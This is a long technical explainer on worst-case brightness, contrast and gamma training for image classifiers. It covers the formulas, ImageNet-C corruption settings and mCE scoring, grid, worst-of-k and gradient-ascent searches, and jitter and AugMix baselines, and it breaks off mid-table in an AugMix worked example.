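# Worst-case brightness, contrast and gamma training and robustness to photometric corruptions

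## Brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation as image changes, and how ImageNet-C measures them

Photometric robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when the light, contrast or colour of a picture changes. A photometric change, such as brightening, alters pixel values without moving pixels the way rotation does. Classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs lose accuracy under such changes, and the common remedy is random colour jitter, which gives each training picture a random brightness, contrast and saturation. Worst-case training instead searches a fixed range for the brightness, contrast or gamma setting at which the current model does worst on each training picture, then trains the model on that version.

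The practical question is whether worst-case training raises accuracy more than random jitter does, or more than AugMix, a method that averages several randomly altered copies of a picture. This can be tested on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs, and on real photographs taken in low light. Understanding the results of either test requires knowing what "brightness" or "contrast" means in the code, because researchers use these words for operations that change a picture in quite different ways.

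### Pixels, classifiers and loss

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue (RGB). Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Black is then (0, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), and three equal numbers make a grey. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers.

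A colour can also be described by its hue, saturation and value (HSV). Value V is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Saturation S is the difference between the largest and smallest, divided by the largest, so greys have S = 0 and a pure red has S = 1. Hue H is the position on the colour wheel. Changing V while keeping H and S fixed multiplies the red, green and blue numbers by the same factor.

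A classifier f takes the numbers of a picture x, returns a probability for each class, and answers with the most probable class. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which that answer matches the true label y, and top-1 error is 100 per cent minus accuracy. Training uses a finer measure, the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose that darkening a picture of a dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer is still correct, so accuracy does not change, but the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. A search for the most damaging setting therefore compares losses, which can rise before the answer changes.

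### The formulas, on three pixels

Every change here is global, meaning one setting applies to all pixels of the image. In the formulas, x is the value of one channel of one pixel on a 0–1 scale. Most of the formulas can produce values outside that range, so the code then applies clip(z), which is 0 when z is below 0, 1 when z is above 1, and z otherwise.

- Additive brightness: x′ = clip(x + b). Positive b lightens and negative b darkens.
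- Multiplicative brightness: x′ = clip(a · x). A factor a above 1 lightens, and one below 1 darkens.
- Brightness in HSV: V′ = clip(V + b), with H and S unchanged.
- Contrast around the mean: x′ = clip(m + c · (x − m)), where m is the mean of that channel over the whole picture. A factor c below 1 pulls every pixel towards the mean, and c above 1 pushes pixels away from it.
- Gamma: x′ = x^γ. PyTorch's *adjust_gamma*, from the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, has this formula with the factor 255 written in, for pictures on the 0–255 scale, and an optional multiplier called gain. mlverse's *transform_adjust_gamma*, the documentation of an R version, adds the direction: γ above 1 makes shadows darker, and γ below 1 makes dark regions lighter.
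- Saturation in HSV: S′ = clip(s · S + t), with H and V unchanged. The offset t is usually 0.

An example image has three pixels: dark (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), medium (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and bright (0.8, 0.7, 0.6). Its channel means are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the pixels' saturations are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25.

| Change | Dark pixel | Middling pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) |
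| Add 0.3 to R, G and B | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.9), clipped |
| Multiply R, G and B by 1.5 | (0.3, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.75, 0.6, 0.3) | (1, 1, 0.9), clipped |
| Add 0.3 to V | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.8, 0.64, 0.32) | (1, 0.875, 0.75), V clipped |
| Contrast factor 0.4 | (0.38, 0.28, 0.22) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.26) | (0.62, 0.52, 0.42) |
| Contrast factor 2 | (0, 0, 0), clipped | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (1, 1, 0.9), clipped |
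| Gamma 2 | (0.04, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.16, 0.04) | (0.64, 0.49, 0.36) |
| Gamma 0.5 | (0.45, 0.32, 0.32) | (0.71, 0.63, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.84, 0.77) |
| Saturation times 0.3 | (0.2, 0.17, 0.17) | (0.5, 0.47, 0.41) | (0.8, 0.77, 0.74) |
| Saturation times 2 | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.33, 0), S clipped | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) |

Adding 0.3 to the bright pixel (0.8, 0.7, 0.6), multiplying it by 1.5 and doubling the contrast all give (1, 1, 0.9) after clipping. Before clipping, the addition gives (1.1, 1, 0.9) and the multiplication gives (1.2, 1.05, 0.9). The original pixel had more red than green, but clipping makes the two equal and shifts the colour towards yellow. No later step can recover the difference. For example, subtracting 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) instead of the original pixel. Clipping therefore removes information that the photometric change alone would have kept. It can also make the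 order of changes matter when a program applies several in a row.

Adding to V also pushes the bright pixel to the maximum, but its three channels keep their ratio of 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6, so its hue and saturation don't change. Differences in lightness can be lost, because two pixels with the same hue and saturation but different original brightness become identical once both reach a V of 1.

Gamma never clips when the gain is 1, because 0 stays 0, 1 stays 1 and all other values stay between them. It redistributes contrast. With γ = 2, the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.03, while the gap between 0.7 and 0.8 grows to 0.15. Raising the result to the power 1/γ undoes this in exact arithmetic, but not fully in a file with 256 levels. With γ = 2 and rounding to the nearest level, the twelve darkest levels all become 0.

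### One name, several operations

Contrast around the mean m equals c · x + (1 − c) · m, which is a multiplication followed by a compensating shift. Dropping the shift, as some papers do, leaves multiplicative brightness. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers against worst-case combinations of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their brightness change is clip(x + δ) and their contrast change is clip(x · δ), both on RGB values. With a factor of 0.4, their contrast change turns the bright pixel above into (0.32, 0.28, 0.24), while contrast around the mean turns it into (0.62, 0.52, 0.42). The first picture is much darker than the original, while the second has the same average lightness.

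Many training scripts take their random colour jitter from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. In the torchvision source hosted on Gemfury, the brightness operation blends the picture with black, which amounts to multiplying its pixel values by the brightness factor. Hsiung and colleagues call this operation contrast. Torchvision's contrast operation blends the picture with the mean of its greyscale version, whereas the formula above uses a separate mean for each channel. As the contrast factor approaches 0, torchvision's operation leaves flat grey, while the formula above leaves a flat field in the picture's average colour.

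Saturation also has two definitions. According to its source code, PyTorch blends the image with its greyscale copy. Kornia, another image library, has one function that scales S in HSV and another that blends with grey. Its source code computes the blend as (1 − factor) · grey + factor · image and limits the result to 0–1. Both methods leave the image unchanged at a factor of 1, but they generally differ at other factors. At a factor of 0, HSV scaling turns a strong red, (0.8, 0, 0), into the light grey (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) because it keeps V at 0.8. Blending turns the same red into a dark grey near 0.24, because the greyscale copy is a weighted average in which red counts for about 0.3. Removing colour in HSV therefore lightens coloured regions, as the table row for "saturation times 0.3" suggests.

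A paper that reports training on "brightness and contrast" has, for these reasons, not yet told the reader which pictures the model trained on.

### How ImageNet-C changes its pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This produced 75 corrupted versions of each picture. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), with brightness in the weather group and contrast in the digital group. Several corruptions, such as fog, vary randomly from picture to picture, but brightness and contrast use the same setting for every picture at a given severity.

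The settings themselves stand in the code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, carries an adapted copy of the released generation code. Its maintainers list three alterations (variable picture sizes, a different motion blur and the removal of one attack), none of which touches the photometric formulas. For pictures larger than 64 pixels a side the constants are these:

| Severity | Brightness: added to V | Contrast: factor c | Saturate: new S before clipping |
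|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 · S |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 · S |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 · S |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 · S + 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 · S + 0.2 |

The brightness corruption only lightens images. It adds a positive constant to V at all five severities, up to a maximum of 1. At severity 5, pure black becomes a mid-grey of 0.5, and every pixel whose largest channel was 0.5 or more ends at V = 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich motivate the corruption by saying that brightness varies with daylight, but it doesn't simulate darker conditions such as dusk. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness to overexposure, but gives little direct evidence about dark photographs, which also carry sensor noise.

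The contrast corruption only lowers contrast, though here too the motivation is wider than the code, since Hendrycks and Dietterich write that contrast can be high or low. The code multiplies each pixel's distance from its channel's mean by a factor below 1, which shrinks all detail but keeps the picture's average colour the same. No values are clipped, because a point between a pixel value and the mean always lies inside the 0–1 range. Information is lost through rounding. At severity 5, a channel that used the full range from 0 to 255 spans only about 13 levels, and the files then go through JPEG compression. This probably explains part of why the corruption is so hard.

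Saturate reduces colour saturation at severities 1 and 2 and increases it at severities 3 to 5, so the five levels do not form a single scale from mild to strong. At severity 5, any pixel with an original saturation of 0.04 or more becomes fully saturated; at severity 4, the threshold is 0.18. The offset also tints greys. The HSV conversion code hosted by TH Nürnberg, a German university, assigns hue 0, which is red, to colourless pixels. Under that convention, severity 5 turns a neutral grey of 0.5 into (0.5, 0.4, 0.4).

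Saturate is also not one of the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) so that researchers could tune their methods without fitting them to the test. The usual summary score leaves these four out, so a method could fail badly on saturation changes without any effect on that score. A claim about the "saturation corruption" therefore needs a separately reported figure.

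ImageNet-C has no gamma corruption. The PyPI page for *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* lists all 19 functions, 15 standard and four extra, and none of them is a power-law change. ImageNet-C therefore doesn't directly test whether training on gamma changes makes a model robust to them. Gamma below 1 lightens an image, as the brightness corruption does, but it leaves black unchanged, while the brightness corruption raises black the most.

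Related benchmarks use the same corruption names with different constants. For images of 32 pixels a side or fewer, the size of those in CIFAR-10, the YAMLE code adds only 0.05 to 0.3 to V and uses contrast factors from 0.75 down to 0.15. Its saturate settings are also weaker, ending at 2.5 · S + 0.2. Severity 5 is therefore a milder test on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C, and a gain on one benchmark does not imply the same gain at the same severity on the other.

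### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

Write E(s, c) for the top-1 error of a classifier on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, on the same pictures. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + E(3, c) + E(4, c) + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + A(3, c) + A(4, c) + A(5, c)],

which researchers state in per cent. A CE of 100 means "as many errors as AlexNet", and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet because some corruptions are harder than others, and they remark that any baseline would serve. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 standard corruptions:

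mCE = [CE(1) + CE(2) + … + CE(15)] / 15.

CE is a ratio to AlexNet's error, so converting it back to accuracy requires AlexNet's error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich list these in an appendix, averaged over the five severities: 56.5 per cent for brightness, 85.3 per cent for contrast and 65.8 per cent for saturate. Their ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained only on clean pictures, has a CE of 57 on brightness and 71 on contrast. Its average error is therefore about 32 per cent on brightened pictures and about 61 per cent on pictures with reduced contrast, against 23.9 per cent on clean pictures. Brightness thus lowers accuracy by about 8 points and contrast by about 37.

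Brightness leaves much less room for improvement than contrast. It has the lowest CE of all 15 corruptions for the ResNet-50, and eliminating its effect entirely would recover only those 8 points of accuracy unless accuracy on clean images also improved. One point of CE corresponds to 0.57 points of accuracy on brightness and 0.85 on contrast. A training method that lowered CE by 10 points on each of the two, and changed nothing else, would lower mCE by only 1.3, so judging photometric training requires the separate brightness and contrast scores.

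Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative CE, which subtracts the classifier's clean error from every E and AlexNet's clean error from every A before taking the ratio. It measures how much corruption raises a classifier's error, separately from its clean error. For the ResNet-50 it is 62 on brightness and 89 on contrast. This measure is useful when a training method changes clean accuracy, because a lower CE may then reflect better accuracy in general, with no particular gain in robustness.

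Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, the official code repository's description as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends testing on the released JPEG files because results vary when the corruptions are recomputed. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a study of a different training method, notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines, and it reports the plain average error alongside mCE. Baselines also differ. The repository's table gives an ordinary ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, and the maintainers point out that the ResNet-50 of Lopes and colleagues, who work on another augmentation method, starts from 80.6. That gap of almost 4 points is larger than the 1.3 points in the example above, so comparisons are safest between models from the same paper.

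The ImageNet-C score weights each severity equally and uses the same settings for every classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this average-case performance, and they contrast it with adversarial robustness, where an attacker picks the most damaging change for each picture and each model. Worst-case photometric training prepares a model for such an attacker, but ImageNet-C tests it on five fixed settings, most of which the attacker might never have chosen.

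Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow other distortions and standard augmentation, even cropping, which overlaps with the shifted pictures in their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. Training with brightness and contrast changes comes close to what they ask researchers to avoid. Multiplying RGB values is a different function from adding to V, but the two give similar results on many pictures, and how similar depends on the training range.

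## How the most damaging setting is found during training

Worst-case training searches for the most damaging setting each time a picture comes up. It cannot reuse an earlier result, because every update changes the model and may change which setting is worst. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million pictures, and training commonly makes 100 passes through it. That requires about 128 million searches, so the amount of computation per search matters a good deal.

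### A minimum over weights and a maximum over settings

Write θ for the weights of the classifier f, the numbers that training adjusts. Let δ stand for a photometric setting, for instance δ = (b, c, γ) for brightness, contrast and gamma together. P(x, δ) is the picture x after that change, and S is the training range. Worst-case training then solves

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(P(x, δ)), y) ],

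where L is the loss, y the true label and E the average over training pictures. Random augmentation has the same form, except that the average loss over S replaces the maximum. If S contains only the setting that changes nothing, both reduce to ordinary training.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, split this kind of problem into two linked parts. The inner problem is to find the worst setting δ* while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is to change the weights, with δ* fixed, so that the loss on the altered picture falls. Training alternates between the two, making one small weight update each time. It finds the worst setting separately for each picture, so the program may darken one photograph in a batch and lighten another.

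S is an interval around each picture as the camera delivered it, and nobody knows how well exposed that picture was, so a photograph that is already dark can be darkened as much as a bright one. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) faced the same difficulty with rotated and shifted pictures. They point out that with a suitably wide S, training minimises an upper bound on the loss over the variants that really occur.

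### Why pixel-wise adversarial training is a different problem

In the best-known kind of adversarial training, the inner problem adds a separate number to every pixel value, which gives 150,528 free numbers for a typical ImageNet input. Hsiung and colleagues limit each number to ±4/255 on ImageNet, a change of at most four brightness levels out of 255, which people hardly notice. Their brightness range is ±0.2, or 51 levels, but the same shift applies to every pixel, so there is only one free number. Robey and colleagues argue that small pixel-wise noise cannot substitute for changes of this kind.

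If g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i, a small brightness shift b changes the loss by about b · Σ g_i, a sum in which positive and negative terms cancel. A pixel-wise attack with band ε can choose the sign of the change to each pixel value, so it raises the loss by about ε · Σ |g_i|. If all the g_i had the same size and independent random signs, the first sum would typically be smaller than the second by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of pixel values (150,528). Real derivatives are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but it is consistent with what Hsiung and colleagues measured on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which kept 69 per cent accuracy under the worst brightness setting and none under the pixel-wise attack.

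Brightness, contrast and gamma involve so few free numbers that a program can try many settings and compare the losses. Pixel-wise training has 150,528 free numbers, too many to search this way, so it relies on gradients.

### Grid search

A grid replaces the training range with a list of evenly spaced values. For brightness between −0.2 and 0.2, the list could be eleven values spaced 0.04 apart. The program makes eleven versions of the picture, computes the loss of each, and trains on the version with the highest loss. Computing each loss takes one forward pass, which is a run of the picture through the network. Only the weight update needs a backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the loss.

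A grid search includes both ends of the range, which is useful if the loss is highest there. It can miss a loss peak narrower than the grid spacing. Its main weakness is that K values for each of N parameters make K^N combinations, so eleven values each for brightness, contrast and gamma already make 1,331.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched for the rotation and shift that most damage a classifier's accuracy. Their grid had 31 angles and five shifts in each of two directions, or 775 combinations per picture. They used it to test finished models but called it prohibitive for training, because it would multiply the training time by roughly the size of the grid. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) also reserves grid search for testing. Grid search is much more practical during training for a single photometric parameter, for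 which eleven values may be enough.

### Worst-of-k

Engstrom and colleagues proposed a substitute that takes less computation. The program draws k settings at random, uniformly and independently, from the training range. It runs a forward pass on each altered picture, then performs the usual weight update on the one with the highest loss. With k = 1 this is ordinary random augmentation, and as k grows the result approaches that of a fine grid.

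Worst-of-k needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any image-editing code, including code that rounds pixels to whole numbers and has no useful derivative. However, it draws each setting independently, so earlier results don't help it choose later settings.

Ten random draws are much less likely to find a damaging setting when there are more parameters. If the damaging settings lie in the top tenth of a single parameter's range, ten draws include at least one of them 65 per cent of the time. If the damage requires brightness, contrast and gamma all to be in the top tenth of their ranges, a single draw succeeds once in a thousand, and ten draws succeed about 1 per cent of the time. Worst-of-10 is therefore close to a full search over brightness alone, but only slightly better than random choice over all three.

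### Gradient ascent on the setting

The remaining method uses the gradient of the loss. Hsiung and colleagues call their version component-wise projected gradient descent (Comp-PGD), although it uses gradient ascent to find a setting with a high loss. For one parameter δ limited to the interval from α to β, it works as follows.

1. Draw the starting value δ_0 uniformly from the interval.
2. Alter the picture with the current value δ_t, run a forward pass for the loss and a backward pass for its derivative with respect to δ.
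3. Move a fixed distance η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new value lies outside the interval, put it back at the nearer end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been T moves, then train on the picture with the last value.

In one line, with clip now limiting the setting to its interval,

δ_(t+1) = clip( δ_t + η · sign(dL/dδ) ), with η = 2.5 · (β − α) / (2T).

The backward pass gives the derivative g_i of the loss with respect to each value of the altered picture, and the chain rule combines these into a single derivative with respect to the setting. For added brightness, this is the sum of g_i over the values that were not clipped to 0 or 1. For multiplication by a factor, it is the sum of g_i · x_i over the same values, where x_i is the value before the change. For gamma, which is not among Hsiung and colleagues' changes, it would be the sum of g_i · x_i^γ · ln x_i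 over all values.

The training uses T = 7 steps. Brightness shifts range from −0.2 to 0.2, and the seven steps together cover 1.25 times the width of that interval. The step size η is therefore about 0.071, and the search can reach either end from any starting point. If it starts at 0.05 and lightening the image raises the loss throughout, the shift moves to 0.121 and then to 0.193. The third step would go past the end of the interval, so the search sets the shift to 0.2, where it stays for the other four steps. Contrast factors range from 0.7 to 1.3, with steps of about 0.107.

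The rule uses only the sign of the derivative, so every step has the same length. A search that reaches a peak inside the interval steps back and forth across it and ends up to one step away. The search also keeps its last value, even if an earlier one had a higher loss. Hsiung and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested finished models. Their test search stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, and turning off this early stopping lowered the attack's success rate by about 2 per cent, presumably because some searches passed a damaging setting and finished on a harmless one. They turn off early stopping during training so that the model is trained on every type of change.

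Comp-PGD optimises several changes in turn, taking seven steps on brightness, then seven on contrast starting from the altered picture, and so on. Hsiung and colleagues also tried optimising all the parameters together, which generally weakened the attack. They tested five combined changes against an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the changes optimised separately, the attack fooled the model on 54 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 31 per cent when all five were optimised together. They attribute the difference to the larger number of variables in the joint search.

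The order of the changes matters too, and five changes have 120 possible orders. Hsiung and colleagues devised a method that learns a damaging order, but for ImageNet training they used random orders to save time.

### What each search costs

The table counts network passes per image in one training step, including those for the weight update. The last column assumes that forward and backward passes take equally long and that the program reuses the selected candidate's forward pass.

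| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost, ordinary training = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10, any number of parameters | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Grid, 11 values of one parameter | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Grid, 11 values of each of three parameters | 1,331 | 1 | 666 |
| Gradient ascent, 7 steps, one parameter | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent, 7 steps on each of three parameters in turn | 22 | 22 | 22 |

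Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 makes training roughly six times slower, close to the factor of 5.5 in the table. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang also give a factor of six in *Beyond Lp Norms*, which tests classifiers against 24 kinds of image change. They note that a forward pass takes less time than a backward pass, which favours the grid and worst-of-k over gradient ascent. Even so, they thought k = 10 might take too much compute for ImageNet, and they trained on single random draws.

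Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, timed one random draw, worst-of-10 and ten steps of gradient ascent on traffic signs. The single draw was the fastest and gradient ascent the slowest. They made snow and rain with a generative network, so they had to run that network for every candidate, whereas a brightness change needs only a formula. They also tried starting gradient ascent from the most damaging candidate found by worst-of-k, which takes as long as the two methods combined.

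Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet training, which combined hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and pixel-wise noise, used the most computation. Each weight update takes 42 gradient steps for one run through the six changes, and training a ResNet-50 took about three days on 64 GPUs. Searching over brightness, contrast and gamma alone would take about half as many steps.

### The disagreement about gradients

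Gradient ascent works well if the loss rises smoothly towards one peak, but if the loss has many small peaks, the search stops at the nearest one.

Engstrom and colleagues found the second situation for rotations and shifts. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had 76 per cent accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy fell to 63 per cent with 200 steps of gradient ascent, 48 per cent with the worst of ten random settings, and 31 per cent with the full grid. Their plots show a loss surface with many low peaks and, on simpler pictures, large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. In pixel-wise attacks, by contrast, different starting points tend to lead to similarly high losses. They suspect that the small peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because these have so few parameters.

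Sehwag and colleagues extended the complaint to other changes, including gamma. They report "very limited success" with gradient-based search and blame a highly non-convex loss. To illustrate this, they plot the loss of one randomly chosen ImageNet picture under changes in perspective, impulse noise, superpixels, clouds and gamma contrast. Impulse noise and clouds involve random patterns, which can make a curve jagged if each setting gets a new pattern. A perspective change resamples the picture, which may also make the curve jagged. Neither explanation applies to gamma, but one gamma curve for one picture is weak evidence about photometric changes in general.

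Hsiung and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. When they applied their five changes in a fixed order, without the pixel-wise noise, gradient ascent fooled models more often than grid search and with less computation. They used ten steps per change and five random starting points. They still describe the loss as highly complex and non-convex.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the number of parameters. With five changes, ten steps and five starts, gradient ascent takes 250 steps. A grid of similar size, 243 points, has only three values per change, so three hues would have to cover the whole colour wheel. Ten values per change would need 100,000 points. Hsiung and colleagues' gradient ascent therefore beat a grid that had to be coarse to limit computation, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' grid covered three parameters, with 31 values for the angle. Neither result shows whether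 gradient ascent would do better or worse than a fine grid over brightness alone.

The step length may matter as well. Engstrom and colleagues moved by 1 per cent of the range at a time, which makes it easy to get stuck on a small peak in the loss. Hsiung and colleagues used steps of at least an eighth of the interval, long enough to jump over narrow peaks, and searched from five starting points, which also makes getting stuck less likely. This is my best guess from the settings alone, since no experiment varied the step length on the same changes.

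Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss along each change for an ordinary model, a pixel-wise robust model and their own model. Their own model had the smoothest, flattest and lowest curves. Gradient ascent may therefore get easier as worst-case training proceeds.

There is less evidence on changes applied one at a time. Hsiung and colleagues ran Comp-PGD from 20 starting points for each change separately and interpreted the resulting traces as showing that the search reaches the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the opposite for brightness on photographs of house numbers, and recommends random draws and worst-of-k over gradient ascent. However, it used a generative network to produce the brightness changes from two abstract parameters. Its explanation is that gradient ascent cannot exploit the geometry of that network's output. Martínez-Martínez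 and colleagues used a similar generative network and got their best results on heavy rain with gradient ascent.

With one or two photometric parameters, there is little need for gradient ascent, because a grid search or worst-of-k sampling is feasible and doesn't depend on the shape of the loss surface. Gradient ascent becomes more useful with three or more parameters, where a grid is too large to search and ten random draws rarely land near the worst combination.

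### How the search changes the strength of training pictures

Searching for the highest loss also changes which strengths the model trains on. Let s be the strength of a change, from 0 (unaltered) to 1 (the end of the training range), and suppose the loss rises with s on every picture. Random augmentation draws s uniformly, with a mean of 0.5. Worst-of-k draws k values and keeps the largest. All k values lie below s with probability s^k, so the strength it keeps has density k · s^(k−1) and mean k/(k + 1).

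| k | Mean strength | Share of pictures with s below 0.5 | Share with s above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.98 | practically none | 99.5% |

With k = 10, only one picture in 1,024 comes from the milder half of the range. A grid that includes the end of the range, or seven steps of Comp-PGD, would choose s = 1 every time, so in this example a better search gives the model less variety.

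The example also shows that comparing worst-of-10 with uniform jitter over the same range changes both the average strength and whether the setting is fitted to each picture. If the loss always rises with s, worst-of-10 produces the same distribution of training pictures as drawing a uniform random number u and setting s = u^(1/10), which needs no search and takes no more compute than ordinary augmentation. Adding a comparison with jitter skewed towards strong settings in this way would separate the two effects. The search can only be worth its extra compute if the worst setting differs between pictures or shifts during training.

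For brightness, worst-of-k might differ from sampling from a fixed distribution, because brightness can change in two directions. If darkening hurts dark photographs most and lightening hurts bright ones most, worst-of-k chooses the direction according to the picture, which no fixed distribution can do. If darkening instead raises the loss on every picture and lightening lowers it, worst-of-10 over a symmetric range lightens only one picture in 1,024, so the model is trained on almost no overexposed pictures.

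Some training recipes also use the unaltered pictures. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues add the loss on the original picture to the loss on the altered one. Hsiung and colleagues tried the TRADES objective, which combines the loss on the original with a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions. They got higher robust accuracy from the plain min-max objective. Both recipes include s = 0 in every update, but mildly altered pictures remain as rare as before.

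## Random colour jitter, AugMix and adversarial mixing

Worst-case training has to outperform methods that do little or no searching. Random colour jitter and AugMix choose all their settings at random. AugMax, a variant of AugMix, searches for a damaging image by varying the proportions in which it averages altered copies of the original, but it chooses the strengths of the alterations at random.

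### Random colour jitter

The usual tool in torchvision is *ColorJitter*, which takes one strength each for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color*, it draws the brightness factor uniformly between max(0, 1 − s) and 1 + s, where s is the brightness strength. Contrast and saturation work the same way. The hue shift lies between −h and h, where h is at most 0.5, or half the colour wheel. ColorJitter draws new factors for every image and applies the changes in random order.

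*ColorJitter* does nothing until the user sets a strength. With a strength of 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation, each factor lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and all three are within 0.1 of the neutral value 1 for only about one image in 64.

The order of the brightness and contrast changes matters because of clipping. The bright pixel in the three-pixel picture from the first section has a red value of 0.8. With a brightness factor of 1.4 and a contrast factor of 0.6, changing contrast first takes this value to 0.65 and then to 0.91. Changing brightness first takes it to 1.12, which is clipped to 1, and the contrast change then lowers it to 0.83.

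Other libraries implement colour jitter with different defaults. Albumentations' *ColorJitter* has a default brightness range of 0.8 to 1.2 and uses slightly different formulas to convert to HSV. FFCV, a data-loading library, leaves out hue and by default changes the brightness of a random half of the images.

Many ImageNet models get their colour changes from a general augmentation policy, which picks operations from a list that also includes rotations and shifts. AutoAugment uses pairs of operations found by automated search, RandAugment applies two random operations at one fixed strength, and TrivialAugment applies a single random operation at a random strength. The table gives torchvision's settings, and the policy rows are computed from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*. *RandomPhotometricDistort* comes from object detection.

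| Recipe | Brightness factor | Contrast factor | Saturation factor | Pictures with a brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorJitter, strength 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | all |
| RandomPhotometricDistort, default | 0.875 to 1.125 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | half |
| AutoAugment, ImageNet policy | none | 0.2 or 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | none |
| RandAugment, default | 0.73 or 1.27 | 0.73 or 1.27 | 0.73 or 1.27 | about 14% |
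| TrivialAugment, default | 0.01 to 1.99 | 0.01 to 1.99 | 0.01 to 1.99 | about 7% |

AutoAugment's ImageNet policy never changes brightness directly, and it changes contrast in only 2 of its 25 pairs of operations. When a study compares worst-case training with "standard augmentation", the baseline may therefore include strong photometric changes or almost none.

### How AugMix builds a picture

Applying many random changes to a picture in a row gives variety but soon produces pictures that no camera would take. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) instead applies several short sequences of changes to separate copies of the picture and averages the results.

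1. Draw three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet(α, α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all such triples are equally likely.
2. Build three chains. For each, draw one, two or three operations with random strengths and apply them to x one after another. Call the results c₁, c₂ and c₃.
3. Average the chains: x_aug = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃.
4. Draw m from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which for α = 1 is uniform between 0 and 1.
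5. Blend with the original: x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · x_aug.

On average, the original picture gets half the weight and each chain gets a sixth. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the blend stays within the 0–1 range.

In this worked example, the three pixels are in a row. Chain 1 is autocontrast, which stretches each channel until its darkest value is 0 and its lightest is 1. Chain 2 shifts the picture one pixel to the left and then solarises it at 0.78, which replaces every value v of at least 0.78 with 1 − v. Chain 3 shifts the picture one pixel to the right. Both shifts fill the gap with black. Suppose the program draws w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and m = 0.4.

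| | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) |
| Chain 1: autocontrast | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Chain 2: shift left, solarise | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Chain 3: shift right | (0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) |
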